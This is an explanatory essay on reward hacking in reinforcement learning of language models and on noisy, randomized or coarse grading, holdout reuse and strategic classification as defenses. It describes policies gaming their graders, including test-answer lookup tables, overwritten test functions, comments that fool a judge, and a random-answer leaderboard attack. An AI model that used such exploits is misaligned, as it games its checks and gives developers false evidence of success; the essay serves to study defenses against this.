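# Deliberately Imperfect Feedback as a Defense Against Policies That Exploit Their Graders

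## How a policy comes to exploit its grader

In reinforcement learning, a developer scores a model's outputs and adjusts the model so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. The scores always contain some errors, and a common failure in training is that the model learns to collect points from these errors instead of doing the task. Researchers have suggested several forms of deliberately imperfect feedback as a defense. These make the scores less exact, for instance by adding noise or rounding, and are meant to reduce what the model gains from exploiting the errors. However, less exact scores also carry less information about the task.

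### Policies, graders and advantages

The policy is the model being trained. Given a prompt, it assigns a probability to each possible output. The grader is whatever turns an output into a number, called the reward. A grader can be a verifier, a judge or a reward model. A verifier is a program that checks the output, for example by comparing an answer with an answer key or running code against tests. A judge is a language model prompted to assess the output. A reward model is a network trained on people's preferences between pairs of outputs.

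Many current systems learn through Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method that the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For each prompt the policy produces a group of outputs (16 per question in the training that DeepSeek described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025)), and the grader scores them all. Each output then receives an advantage, which measures how much better it scored than the rest of its group:

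$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of output $i$, $G$ is the size of the group, and std is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training raises the probability of outputs with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative advantage, in proportion to the size of the advantage.

Suppose the task is to write a function that counts the days between two dates, and the verifier runs each submission on five pairs of dates. The policy writes four programs. One is correct and gets a reward of 1, while the other three mishandle leap years and get 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so the correct program has an advantage of 0.75/0.433, or 1.73, and each incorrect program has an advantage of −0.58.

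Only relative differences in reward within the group affect the advantages. If all four programs earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt. Adding ten points to all four rewards, or halving them, doesn't change the advantages.

### What counts as reward hacking

Now suppose one of the three failures is replaced by a program that does no date arithmetic and passes by looking up the five expected answers in a table. The policy could write this table because it could see the tests. The rewards are now 1, 1, 0 and 0, and the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. Training reinforces the table as much as the correct program, whose advantage has dropped from 1.73 to 1. It also pushes down more strongly than before on the two failed programs that do attempt the date arithmetic, which may be only one leap-year rule short of a solution. On a hard problem,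 a table is much easier to get right than a real solution, so tables will be rewarded more often and their share of the policy's outputs will grow.

This is reward hacking, which means earning high reward by exploiting a grader's errors instead of doing the task. The table is one exploit, and real policies find many others. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) describes coding runs in which the policy could overwrite the function that tested its code. Some of the resulting programs checked only a few cases with hard-coded answers, some printed the test values without comparing them to anything, and some included wrong tests that matched their own wrong solutions. To measure reward hacking, researchers sometimes use tasks whose tests contradict the instructions, as in *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026). Any program that passes must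 have hacked or special-cased the tests.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. They compare the true reward, which expresses what the designer wants, with the proxy reward that training uses. Let $J_{\text{true}}(\pi)$ and $J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi)$ be the average rewards that a policy $\pi$ earns under each. The two rewards are hackable if there are policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ for which

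$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi').$$

A step from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ then looks like progress and is a loss.

Their example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where each clean room is truly worth 1. A proxy that ignores the kitchen is unhackable, because it never scores a worse choice of rooms above a better one. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it scores a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen together. A proxy that gives 1 for every room can also be hackable if the rooms differ in true value. It is unhackable if the attic, bedroom and kitchen are truly worth 1, 1.5 and 2. But if the kitchen is worth 3, the proxy scores the attic and bedroom, together worth 2.5, above the kitchen alone.

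Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all policies, including those that act partly at random, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is the same for every policy. A developer therefore cannot expect to blur or simplify a grader until no exploit is left. But they also point out that a hackable proxy need not lead to actual hacking, since training may never reach the bad policies. Any benefit from imperfect feedback therefore has to come from making training settle less often on exploits that still exist.

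In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) consider that definition too strict for practice and define hacking relative to a base policy, such as ordinary human driving. A proxy is reasonable if it correlates with the true reward on the base policy's behavior, and a policy optimized for that proxy is hacking if it ends with a lower true reward than the base policy had. In their traffic simulation, the proxy is average speed. Self-driving cars trained on it block the highway on-ramps, which keeps the highway fast but leaves the cars on the ramp waiting indefinitely. This threshold is lenient as a test of a defense, because a policy that exploits its grader still passes if its true reward ends slightly above the base policy's, no matter how much better honest training would have made it.

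### When proxy and gold scores part

Detecting this requires a second measurement. Training uses a proxy score, while a gold score is a better measure of quality that is kept out of training. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) built what became the standard experiment in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters to label 100,000 pairs of outputs. They trained proxy reward models of various sizes on these labels, nearly all much smaller than the gold model, and then optimized policies against the proxies. Both scores rose at first, but then the gold score peaked and fell while the proxy score kept rising.

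They fitted the gold score in reinforcement learning with a simple curve,

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d),$$

where $d$ is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the policy's output probabilities have moved from those of the model it started from. The coefficient $\alpha$ governs the early gain and $\beta$ the later loss. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, so a smaller $\beta$ leaves more room for useful training before the decline. One value of $\alpha$ fitted proxies of every size; only $\beta$ changed with the size of the proxy.

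Early in training, exploits are rare among the policy's outputs, and most outputs that score better really are better. As the policy improves, it runs out of easy ways to raise its score by producing better work, and it starts to produce outputs unlike those on which the grader was reliable.

The same pattern appeared when DeepSeek trained a model against a reward model for helpfulness. The reward rose while performance on Codeforces, a set of programming contests, fell. For the final system, DeepSeek used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps of the second stage of reinforcement learning. *DeepSeek-R1* cites reward hacking as the reason for not using reward models on reasoning tasks. The gold score can also fall when a policy is trained against a language-model judge. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained policies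 to write stories for such judges. In one run, the policy's gold rating peaked at 803 and had dropped to 501 by step 460. The gold grader, though better than the proxy, was also imperfect. It was a trained model that agreed with readers' votes on 79% of held-out story pairs.

The usual safeguard is a KL penalty, which grows as the policy moves away from the model it started from. Gao and colleagues found that in their setting it worked much like stopping the training early, since the penalty did not raise the gold score at a given distance from the starting model.

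### Random and systematic errors

Graders can reward bad outputs (false positives) or reject good ones (false negatives). Accepting a lookup table because it passes five tests is a false positive. As an example of a false negative, *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, describes a checker that compares strings and so may reject "0.5" when the answer key has "1/2".

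For reward hacking, the direction of an error matters less than whether a policy can learn to produce it. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, 2026) call an error random if, given the output's true quality, it does not depend on the prompt or on anything in the output. A systematic error is tied to a feature of the output, such as a keyword or a format.

Two hypothetical judges each accept one wrong program in ten at the start of training. Judge A picks them at random. Judge B accepts every wrong program that contains the comment "all tests pass", which one in ten happens to contain at that point, and rejects the rest. Under judge A, wrong programs earn 0.1 on average with or without the comment. Its errors reward different mistakes each time, so no particular mistake is consistently reinforced over many groups. Under judge B, a wrong program earns 1 with the comment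 and 0 without it, so every group that contains a wrong program with the comment pushes the policy toward using it, and the comment spreads. By the time all wrong programs contain the comment, judge B's false-positive rate has risen from 10% to 100%, while judge A's is still 10%.

Systematic false negatives usually do less harm than systematic false positives, because the policy can learn to avoid whatever triggers them. A policy that keeps losing points for writing "0.5" can start writing "1/2".

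With more than one grader, it also matters whether they share the same error. Judge B may be the only one that wrongly favors a comment, in which case a second judge would catch the mistake. Or both may favor it, perhaps because they learned from similar data. A policy facing several graders at once may gain little by exploiting an error that only one of them makes, but it can exploit an error they all share as easily as an error in a single grader.

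### Four ways to make feedback less exact

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) proposed some of these ideas in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Their list of possible partial remedies for reward hacking included capping the reward, combining several rewards by their average, minimum or a quantile, and blinding a system to how its reward is generated. They noted that a cap can remove the attraction of rare strategies with enormous rewards, but it doesn't stop a cleaning robot that is rewarded for seeing no mess from closing its eyes. They also noted that some bad behaviors may raise all the combined rewards.

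Current proposals fall into four kinds. A developer can add noise to the reward, by adding a random amount to each score or flipping a share of the verdicts, in the hope that the noise will hide the gain from an exploit. The developer can also change the criteria, the tests or the judge at random during training, so that an exploit that works at one step may fail at the next. A third kind, the uncertainty penalty, reduces the reward more when the grader's estimated uncertainty is higher, or when there is more disagreement within an ensemble (several graders whose scores the developer combines). *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) explains mathematically why combining graders' scores can reduce reward hacking. Finally, the developer can make the scores coarser, using a few levels instead of a fine scale, so that small features of an output no longer raise the score.

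All four proposals reduce the reward for exploits, at least some of the time, but they can also reduce the reward for honest work. Because GRPO compares outputs only with one another, reducing both rewards equally accomplishes nothing. The test of each proposal is therefore whether it reduces the reward for exploits more than the reward for honest work.

The four date programs show how demanding that is. Suppose some measure halves the lookup table's reward and leaves the correct program's alone. The rewards become 1, 0.5, 0 and 0, and the advantages become +1.51 for the correct program, +0.30 for the table and −0.90 for each failure. This is an improvement, but training still reinforces the table. If the measure also halves the correct program's reward, the advantages of both return to +1. And if the problem is so hard that no honest attempt succeeds, the table is the only one of the four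 attempts to earn any reward, and its advantage is 1.73 whether it earns 1 or 0.5. Some variants of GRPO don't divide by the standard deviation, and in those, halving the reward would halve the push toward the table but not remove it.

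## Random incentives for people who game the rules

The idea that unpredictable rewards discourage gaming is older than reinforcement learning. In 1830 the philosopher Jeremy Bentham argued that candidates for the civil service would have to study the whole syllabus if they could not know which part the examination would cover. In 2004 Bevan and Hood, writing about English hospitals that gamed their published performance targets, recommended "more randomness in the assessment of performance" for the same reason. In later theorists' models, randomness can deter gaming, but whether it does depends on how people feel about risk and on what they give up by gaming.

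### A worker who can't tell which task will pay

Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, study an employer who needs two tasks done and a worker who finds one of them cheaper. Only the worker knows which. If the worker puts effort $e_c$ into the cheap task and $e_d$ into the dear one, the cost to the worker is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(e_c + \lambda e_d)^2,$$

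where $\lambda$, at least 1, is how many times dearer the second task is. The employer's benefit is $(\delta e_{\min} + e_{\max})/(\delta + 1)$, in which $e_{\min}$ and $e_{\max}$ are the smaller and larger of the two efforts. A large $\delta$ means that the neglected task matters most. The employer can't observe effort, only a performance measure for each task, which is effort plus luck.

If the employer announces the same rate of pay for both tasks, the worker does only the easier one. To get both done, the employer would have to pay $\lambda$ times as much for the harder task, but the employer doesn't know which task that is. Letting the worker choose between two contracts doesn't help. A contract with extra pay for task 1 is meant for workers who find task 1 harder, but it is even more attractive to those who find it easier. Ederer and colleagues prove that no menu of announced linear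 contracts can get both types of worker to do both tasks, however small the difference in difficulty.

In their alternative, the employer announces that one task will pay a rate $\beta$ and the other a lower rate $k\beta$, then flips a coin to decide which is which after the worker has chosen how to divide effort between them. In the simplest case $k$ is 0, so only one task pays anything.

A worker who neglects the dear task now faces a gamble. Pay is high if the coin picks the cheap task and low if it picks the dear one, and the difference is $\beta(e_c - e_d)$. A risk-averse worker values an extra dollar more when pay is low. With the utility function in the model, where $r$ measures risk aversion, that dollar is worth $\exp[r\beta(e_c - e_d)]$ times as much as a dollar when pay is high. Effort on the dear task earns money only in the low-pay case, so it works as insurance. The worker keeps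 moving effort toward the dear task until the extra value of the insurance no longer covers its extra cost:

$$\exp[r\beta(e_c - e_d)] = \lambda, \qquad\text{so}\qquad e_c - e_d = \frac{\ln \lambda}{r\beta}.$$

Suppose one task is 20% harder than the other ($\lambda = 1.2$) and the rate is $\beta = 1$. With risk aversion of $r = 4$, the worker puts 0.23 into the easier task and 0.19 into the harder one. With $r = 1$, the split is 0.31 and 0.12. Below about $r = 0.4$, the worker abandons the harder task. A risk-neutral worker treats the coin flip as a certain payment of half the rate on each task, and so does only the easier one.

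### What the risk costs the employer

Workers dislike gambles, so the employer has to pay them more to accept one. Flipping a coin to decide which task to pay for adds a risk, although a very risk-averse worker removes most of it by balancing effort between the two. Pay also depends more on luck, because good luck on one task can no longer offset bad luck on the other, as it does when both are paid equally. If luck on the two tasks is independent, the extra pay needed to compensate for it doubles for the same total effort.

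The paper's formulas show how these costs compare with the gain. With $\lambda = 1.2$, $\delta = 3$, $r = 4$ and independent luck with a variance of 0.02, an employer who knew which task the worker found easier could earn 0.086. Without that knowledge, the employer earns 0.045 from the best announced menu and 0.061 from paying for one task chosen by coin flip. The coin flip therefore recovers about 40% of what the employer loses by not knowing.

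Ederer and colleagues also prove that an announced contract is better if the employer knows which task the worker prefers, if the worker has no preference and luck on the two tasks is not perfectly correlated, if the worker is not risk-averse enough to do both tasks, or if the employer's need for balance is no stronger than the worker's preference for one task ($\delta \le \lambda$). Opacity can be better only if the employer values balance enough. It is more likely to be better if the worker's preference is weak, if the worker is very risk-averse, or if luck has little effect on the two tasks or is highly correlated between them. In the limit of each of these last three conditions, the coin flip earns the employer as much as knowing the worker's type would.

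All of this assumes that pay rises linearly with measured performance. With more complicated contracts, the employer could announce a fixed formula that gives the worker the same expected utility as the coin flip for every choice of effort. This formula would cost the employer less because it carries less risk. Ederer and colleagues exclude such contracts because people find them hard to understand. They cite an experiment by Abeler and Jäger in which people facing complex incentives chose efforts further from the payoff-maximizing level than people facing simple ones.

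### Applicants who fake a qualification

Strategic classification is the study of decisions about people who can alter their own data at a cost. For example, when a university publishes its admission rule, applicants pay for test coaching that raises their scores without making them better students. Each applicant weighs the cost of coaching against the improved chance of acceptance. Randomness in the rule can discourage such gaming even if applicants are not averse to risk.

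Suppose 50 of 100 applicants are qualified and hold a certificate. The other 50 are unqualified and can fake one. Acceptance is worth 1 to each applicant, and faking costs 0.6. If the institution accepts every certificate, faking brings a net gain of 0.4, so all 50 unqualified applicants do it. If it accepts each certificate with 50% probability, the expected benefit of faking is 0.5, which is less than the cost, so nobody does it. But the qualified applicants' chance of acceptance falls from 100% to 50%.

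| Rule | Fakers | Qualified accepted | Unqualified accepted | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept every certificate | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Accept half of the certificates | 0 | 25 | 0 | 75 |
| Accept every certificate, and 40% of those without | 0 | 50 | 20 | 80 |

The last rule avoids rejecting qualified applicants by admitting some unqualified ones. It deters faking because a certificate raises the chance of acceptance by only 0.6, which is no more than the cost of faking one. This assumes that an applicant who would just break even stays honest. In general, if faking costs $c$, between 0 and 1, the best such rule gets a fraction $(1 + c)/2$ of decisions right. At a cost of 0.1 that is only 55%, and if faking is free it is 50%, no better than accepting everyone.

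The last row follows an example by Braverman and Garg (2020), in *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification*. With a faking cost of 0.5, their random rule is right 75% of the time, against 50% for any fixed rule. They also show that randomness is often unnecessary if accuracy is all that matters. Suppose applicants with a score of at least 50 out of 100 are qualified, and each extra point costs a third of the value of acceptance. A university can then accept exactly the qualified applicants by setting the bar at 52. Applicants at 50 and 51 raise their scores to 52, while those at 49 don't try because the three extra points would cost as much as acceptance is worth. Random acceptance becomes useful when the bar can't be raised, as with the certificate, or when some changes are free.

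However, the higher bar makes qualified applicants spend effort proving that they qualify. Braverman and Garg therefore define efficiency as accuracy minus this wasted effort. For applicants described by a single number, and under mild assumptions about the effort needed to change it, they prove that some rule with the highest possible efficiency gives nobody a reason to change their number. Under such a rule, the chance of acceptance never rises faster than the effort needed to raise the number, so applicants near the cutoff usually face a lottery.

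### Why an institution would abandon the lottery

Once everyone is honest because of the lottery, the institution knows that every certificate is real. It would then make better decisions by accepting all of them, getting all 100 right in the example above. But applicants who expect this will fake certificates again. Braverman and Garg prove that, in their setting, whenever a random rule is more accurate than every fixed rule, the institution can do even better by departing from it after the applicants have acted. There may also be legal objections to treating identical applicants differently, and a single college among many has little reason to maintain a lottery for the good of all.

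Their remedy is to add noise to the data the institution receives. If a random half of uncertified applicants appear certified, then at a faking cost of 0.5 a fixed rule that accepts everyone who appears certified is right 75% of the time. The institution cannot remove the noise because it never sees the clean data. In another example, one group of applicants can game the rule more easily than another, and enough noise makes the institution's best rule equally accurate for both.

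The employer in Ederer and colleagues' model has less trouble keeping a promise to choose the pay formula by coin flip. The two types of worker are equally common and mirror each other, so the employer expects the same output on both tasks and doesn't mind flipping the coin. If the employer instead chooses the formula after seeing the results, the worker balances effort even more, because the task that received more effort is then less likely to be the one that pays well. Commitment is therefore a problem only if the evaluator gains by breaking the promise.

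### Drawing one of two rules

Real applicants have more than one feature they can alter. Geary and Gouk (2025), in *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers*, consider an institution that publishes two rules and draws one at random for each applicant. Let $R(f)$ be the error rate of rule $f$ when it is used alone and applicants respond to it, and let $R(Q)$ be the error rate of the 50:50 mixture. The mixture's advantage is

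$$\Lambda = R(f) + R(f') - 2R(Q).$$

They prove that the mixture beats the best single rule exactly when $\Lambda$ exceeds the sum of the amounts by which $f$ and $f'$, each used alone, fall short of it. The worse the two rules are on their own, the larger the gain from mixing must be, and if both are already the best available, any gain is enough.

The gain has three possible sources. Suppose a lender checks either income or repayment history, a loan is again worth 1, and the cost of faking both records is the sum of the costs of faking each.

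- **Dilution.** An applicant would fail both checks, and can fake income for 0.3 and history for 0.7. Either rule alone would be worth gaming. Against the mixture, faking income alone brings 0.5 for 0.3, while faking both costs as much as the loan is worth. The applicant fakes income and gets the loan half the time instead of always.
- **Deterrence.** If faking either record costs 0.6, each rule alone would still be worth gaming. Against the mixture, one fake brings only 0.5 and two cost 1.2, so the applicant fakes nothing.
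- **Settling.** An applicant already passes the income check and could fake the history for 0.6. Against the mixture this would raise the chance of a loan from 50% to 100%, which is worth only 0.5, so the applicant leaves things as they are.

Creditworthy applicants who fail a check can end up in the same positions. The mixture helps only if it stops more unqualified people than qualified ones, which is most likely when both rules are accurate but respond to different kinds of faking.

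Geary and Gouk tested this with pairs of decision trees on three datasets and simulated the gaming. The best mixture they found raised accuracy over the best single tree by up to 0.13 on card fraud, 0.08 on consumer credit and 0.15 on houses. Each figure is the gain at the level of gaming difficulty that most favored the mixture. The mixture had no advantage when gaming was so hard that nobody did it or so easy that everybody did. Adding more trees brought little further benefit.

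They also compared the mixture with a single rule that the institution keeps secret. At first the secret rule worked as well as the mixture or better. But when applicants shared their results, they worked out which rule was in use, and on the fraud data secrecy's advantage disappeared within 100 shared decisions. The mixture kept its advantage even when applicants knew everything about it except the next draw.

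The applicants in these simulations care only about their average payoff, and more cautious people would be easier to deter. *Ambiguous Strategic Classification* (Hikri and Rosenfeld, 2026) models extremely cautious people. An institution publishes a set of possible rules without saying how likely each is, and people game only if they can satisfy every rule in the set. On artificial data, accuracy rose from 88.4% with one published rule to 94.5% with two and 99.2% with three. These data suited the method, since three linear rules determined who was qualified. In a second artificial dataset, enlarging the set at first reduced the burden on qualified people of making sure they were accepted, but then increased it.

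### Which assumptions hold for a trained policy

These results assume risk aversion, costly manipulation and an evaluator who really does randomize. The last assumption is the easiest to satisfy in training, because a developer can write the random draw into the training code. The policy doesn't have to believe a promise, since it learns from the rewards it actually gets. If exploits disappear under random grading, the developer may still be tempted, as the university was, to return to exact grading. The change will look like an improvement, but exploits will be rewarded again.

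Keeping a fixed grader secret is a weaker defense. A policy that produces 16 outputs per prompt receives more than 100 scores from seven prompts. It learns much less from each score than the ideal reasoners in Geary and Gouk's simulation, but a training run supplies far more scores.

Standard training doesn't include risk aversion. It reinforces whatever earns more on average, so it ignores noise with a mean of zero (the proof is in a later section). A policy trained this way resembles the worker with $r = 0$, who responds to a coin flip between two pay formulas as if the employer had announced their average. Risk aversion couldn't make a difference with a verifier that returns only 1 or 0, because a higher chance of getting the 1 is always better, however much one dislikes risk.

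A developer could build risk aversion into the reward, for example by giving less and less for each additional point on the same criterion. But then the diminishing reward, rather than the randomness, would discourage gaming. If the grader can score both criteria on every output, the developer can compute the average over the coin flip and use it as the reward, with less noise. The objection that people find such formulas confusing doesn't apply to a policy. Randomness is still useful if scoring every criterion on every output would be too expensive.

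The analogy with people is weakest when it comes to the cost of manipulation. Random acceptance stopped the certificate fakers because it cut the benefit of faking to 0.5 and left the cost at 0.6. A policy usually has no such separate cost subtracted from its reward. Suppose it solves a problem honestly 70% of the time, while an exploit always passes. If the grader accepts passing outputs only half the time, the average reward falls from 0.7 to 0.35 for honest work and from 1 to 0.5 for the exploit, so the exploit still earns more. The policy gives up the reward for honest work when it uses the exploit, but random acceptance halves that reward too. Randomness that affected only exploits would lower their average reward without lowering the reward for honest work. A later section covers exploits that are rewarded only some of the time.

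A KL penalty comes closest to a real manipulation cost. With this penalty, halving the average reward could make the gain from an exploit far from the starting model smaller than the penalty for reaching it. But if training maximizes average reward minus the penalty, doubling the penalty has the same effect and requires no randomness. Either change would also hold back real improvements that are just as far from the starting model.

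Some of the benefit remains even for a policy that is indifferent to risk and maximizes only its average reward. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply to AI training the same multitask economic model that Ederer and colleagues build on. A system divides limited effort among several aspects of quality, with diminishing returns to each, and neglects the aspects that the evaluator doesn't measure. The paper keeps the measured aspects fixed, but suppose an evaluator can measure only one of two equally valuable aspects at a time. If it always measures the same one, work on the other is never rewarded. If it chooses at random each time, work on each brings half the reward on average, and diminishing returns then favor working on both.

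Dilution also applies to graders, because it requires only that an exploit work on one grader and fail on the other. If a developer picks one of two graders at random for each output, an exploit that fools only one earns half as much on average as it would if that grader scored every output. Work that both graders accept keeps its full reward, but so does an exploit of an error they share.

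## Noisy answers from a holdout set

Statisticians can prove that, in one setting, less exact feedback prevents a kind of exploitation. The setting is the use of a holdout set, which is data that a developer keeps out of training in order to test a model. Every finite sample has accidental features. In *Guilt Free Data Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues call these idiosyncrasies and point out that they would disappear in a new sample from the same source. A model built without knowledge of the holdout set can't have fitted the set's idiosyncrasies, so its score there is a fair estimate of how it will do on new data. But developers usually look at the score, change the model and test it again. Each score reveals a little about the holdout set, and over many rounds the model can come to fit the idiosyncrasies too.

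### Climbing a leaderboard with random answers

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, show how far this can go in a competition. On Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning contests, competitors submit predictions for data whose correct labels are hidden. A public leaderboard shows each submission's score on some of the labels, and the remaining labels decide the final ranking. Suppose every label is a yes or a no. A competitor can climb the leaderboard without looking at the data:

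1. Submit $k$ lists of random answers.
2. Keep the lists that score above half.
3. For each question, take the majority answer among the kept lists, and submit the result.

If the leaderboard uses 4,000 labels, a random list of answers scores 50% on average, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points. The lists that score above 50% average about 50.6%. They do so by luck, but their answers are still right slightly more often than wrong on these labels, so a majority vote among them combines many slight advantages into a large one. If the competitor submits 400 random lists, the vote scores about 57% by a normal approximation, and with 1,000 lists it scores about 61%. The competitor would still score 50% on average on any other labels.

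Blum and Hardt prove that with $n$ labels the gain is at least of order

$$\sqrt{k/n},$$

with probability at least two-thirds. Four times as many submissions therefore double the gain. In their simulation, the final list did much better than chance on the 4,000 leaderboard labels and no better than chance on 8,000 others.

Kaggle rounded its scores to five decimal places, which doesn't stop the attack. The proof only requires each reported score to be accurate to within $1/\sqrt{n}$, or 1.6 percentage points for 4,000 labels, so random errors smaller than that don't stop it either.

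### How Thresholdout answers

Larger noise does let a holdout set answer more questions. If the set returns exact averages and each question may depend on earlier answers, the number of data points it needs can grow in proportion to the number of questions. Dwork and colleagues prove that adding suitable independent noise to every answer reduces this to roughly the square root of the number of questions, so a holdout set of $n$ points can answer about $n^2$ questions. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient algorithm can do much better for arbitrary questions.

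Thresholdout, which Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) introduced in *The reusable holdout*, gets past this limit by giving most questions an answer that reveals almost nothing about the holdout set. The analyst can use the training set freely but can reach the holdout set only through the algorithm. A question is any quantity between 0 and 1 to average over the data, such as whether a model classifies an example correctly. For each question, Thresholdout does the following:

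1. It computes the average on the training set and on the holdout set.
2. It compares the gap between them with a threshold, such as 0.04, plus random noise.
3. If the gap is below the noisy threshold, it returns the training average, which the analyst already knows.
4. If the gap is above it, the algorithm returns the holdout average plus fresh noise, and deducts one from a budget.
5. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

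Suppose a model is right on 71% of the training set and 70% of the holdout set. Thresholdout will most likely return 71%, so the analyst learns only that the two scores are close. If another model is right on 80% of the training set and 70% of the holdout set, Thresholdout might return 70.4%. The analyst then learns that the model has overfitted the training set, and roughly how accurate it is on new data.

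Each noisy answer uses up part of the budget. Without this limit, an analyst could ask the same question thousands of times, average out the noise, and recover the holdout average almost exactly.

The same researchers' technical paper, *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), states the guarantee. Let $m$ be the number of questions and $B$ the budget. With probability at least $1-\beta$, every answer is within $\tau$ of the true average for the population, until $B$ questions have overfitted the training set. For this the holdout set needs a number of points of order

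$$\frac{\ln(m/\beta)}{\tau^2}\,\sqrt{B\,\ln\!\left(\frac{\ln(m/\beta)}{\tau}\right)}.$$

The first factor is the holdout size required for $m$ questions that the analyst fixed in advance. The square root is the extra factor required when each question can depend on earlier answers. The number of questions can therefore grow exponentially with the size of the holdout set, as long as the number that overfit grows more slowly than the square of that size.

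The constants in the proof are very large. For 1,000 questions, a tolerance of 0.1, 95% confidence and a budget of ten, they require about 17 million holdout points. The experiment by Dwork and colleagues used much less data than the proof requires, so it is evidence that the method works beyond what they proved.

### An experiment on random labels

They generated training and holdout sets of 10,000 points each. Every point had 10,000 attributes and a label, all random and unrelated, so no classifier could truly be right more than 50% of the time. A simulated analyst looked for attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction on both sets, chose the 500 with the strongest training correlations, and predicted each label by a vote of those attributes. With an ordinary holdout set, the resulting classifier appeared to be right more than 63% of the time on both sets, but it was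 right only half the time on fresh data.

The holdout set failed to expose the error because the analyst had already used it to choose the attributes. Dwork and colleagues note that cross-validation, which repeats the test on different splits of the data, would fail for the same reason.

They then repeated the experiment using Thresholdout with a threshold of 0.04. An attribute's correlation typically differs between the training and holdout sets by about 0.014 by chance, so for most attributes the analyst got back the training correlation and learned almost nothing about the holdout set. The final classifier still overfitted the training set but not the holdout set, and Thresholdout could report its accuracy correctly to within the threshold. In a second experiment, 20 of the attributes were related to the label. The analyst still found a good classifier, so Thresholdout had not hidden the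 real pattern.

### Why limited information prevents overfitting

The proof uses differential privacy, a condition that computer scientists devised to protect individuals' records in a database. An algorithm $M$ satisfies it if, for any two datasets $S$ and $S'$ that differ in one point, and any set $O$ of possible outputs,

$$\Pr[M(S)\in O] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(S')\in O] + \delta.$$

With small $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, replacing one point barely changes the probability of any output.

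Suppose an analyst uses such outputs to choose a model. If one holdout point had been replaced with a fresh one, the analyst would have chosen each possible model with almost the same probability. The chosen model therefore can't do much better on the original point, on average, than on a fresh one. This is true of every holdout point, so the model's average score on the holdout set must be close to its average on new data.

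The random lists succeed on the leaderboard because exact scores violate this condition. One label can decide whether a list scores just above half, and so whether the competitor keeps it. Each kept list reveals very little about any one label, but the majority vote combines hundreds of these hints.

Two properties of differential privacy make the argument work over many rounds. Nothing the analyst does with the answers can weaken the protection, and a sequence of private algorithms is still private, with a somewhat larger $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$. The proof therefore needs no assumptions about how the analyst chooses the next question.

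### Reporting only clear improvements

Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, limits the information it reveals without adding noise. It reports a new score only if the submission beats the competitor's previous best by more than a fixed step $\eta$, and it rounds that score to a multiple of $\eta$. Otherwise it repeats the previous best.

Since errors lie between 0 and 1, there can be only about $1/\eta$ such improvements, however many submissions there are. A short record of when they happened and what the leaderboard showed is therefore enough to reconstruct everything the competitor has learned. For a given strategy, each possible record leads to one next submission, so the set of possible submissions is fixed before anyone draws the sample and is small enough for a standard bound to cover all of them at once.

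A larger step makes the scores coarser, while a smaller one reveals more. With the best choice of step, the error in the best score so far is at most of order

$$\left(\frac{\log(kn)}{n}\right)^{1/3}.$$

With 4,000 labels, increasing the number of submissions from 10 to 1,000 multiplies the random-list attack's gain on an ordinary leaderboard by ten but raises the Ladder's bound by only about 13%. Blum and Hardt also prove that no leaderboard can guarantee an error below order $\sqrt{\log(k)/n}$, even if competitors ignore the feedback. In *Climbing a shaky ladder*, Hardt (2017) added randomness to the Ladder and improved the bound's dependence on $n$ from $n^{-1/3}$ to $n^{-0.4}$. Halving the bound then takes about 5.7 times as much data instead of 8.

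The Ladder's guarantee is weaker than Thresholdout's, because it tracks only the best score and doesn't estimate the quality of every submission. Competitors can weaken it further by opening extra accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the data needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts. But the rule does little harm to honest competitors. When Blum and Hardt applied a version that sets its step size automatically to 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle contest on photo quality, only a few places among the top ten changed, and the differences were not statistically significant.

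### How much competitors really overfit

Real competitors seem to overfit much less than the random-list attack suggests. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) examined more than a hundred Kaggle competitions and, according to *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021), found little evidence of substantial overfitting to the test data.

One possible reason, suggested earlier by Blum and Hardt, is that developers who use the holdout set only to check whether a new model clearly beats the last one are in effect following the Ladder's rule. The number of possible answers may also matter. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019), in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, prove that even the strongest attack gains less when each question has many possible answers instead of two.

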